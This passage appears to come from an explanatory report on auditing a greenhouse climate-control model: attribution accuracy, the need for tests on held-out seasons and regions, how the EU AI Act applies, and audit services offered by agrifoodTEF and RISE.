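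Hemmat and Fatemi also check whether the differences in attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Their attribution method replaces one input at a time with an average value, and the differences it produces often do not add up to that change. For random forests, the mismatch averaged 29.6, compared with a total change in attributions of 36.2. Exact SHAP values avoid this particular problem.

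Their 45 comparisons involved models with different settings or designs, but the models in each comparison were all trained on the same data. The method therefore still has to be tested on models retrained with data from a new season. It can show that the controller now relies less on, say, the screen's position, but the auditor has to repeat the held-out tests to find out whether that is an improvement.

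### Legal duties and audit services

European law probably does not require such an audit for this controller. Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires data to suit the intended geographical setting, but only for high-risk systems. If it applied, a provider that had trained the controller in Bleiswijk and wanted to sell it in Spain would have to consider whether Dutch data were suitable. The provider would not specifically have to hold out a region or a season for testing.

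But the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, does not include growing crops. The controller could still be high-risk if it served as a safety component of equipment that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, so a provider should check this for each installation. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

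A grower or developer can also pay for an audit from agrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities for AI in farming. Its "AI Explainability Audit" checks whether a system's explanations are clear, accurate and relevant to farmers. The audit focuses on results, "not the technical details", and its description does not mention testing in another season or region. Bashir and colleagues' charts might do well in this audit, since growers are familiar with air temperature and blackout screens.

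A customer who wants to know whether the controller will transfer should probably ask about agrifoodTEF's *AI model evaluation and verification* service instead. It ranges from ordinary performance measures to formal methods, which can check mathematically whether a system meets a safety requirement. The customer works out the requirements with RISE, a Swedish research institute, and could ask to include tests on held-out compartments and weeks. RISE also offers a risk assessment service for the EU AI Act. The first customer for that service makes automated quality-control systems for factories.
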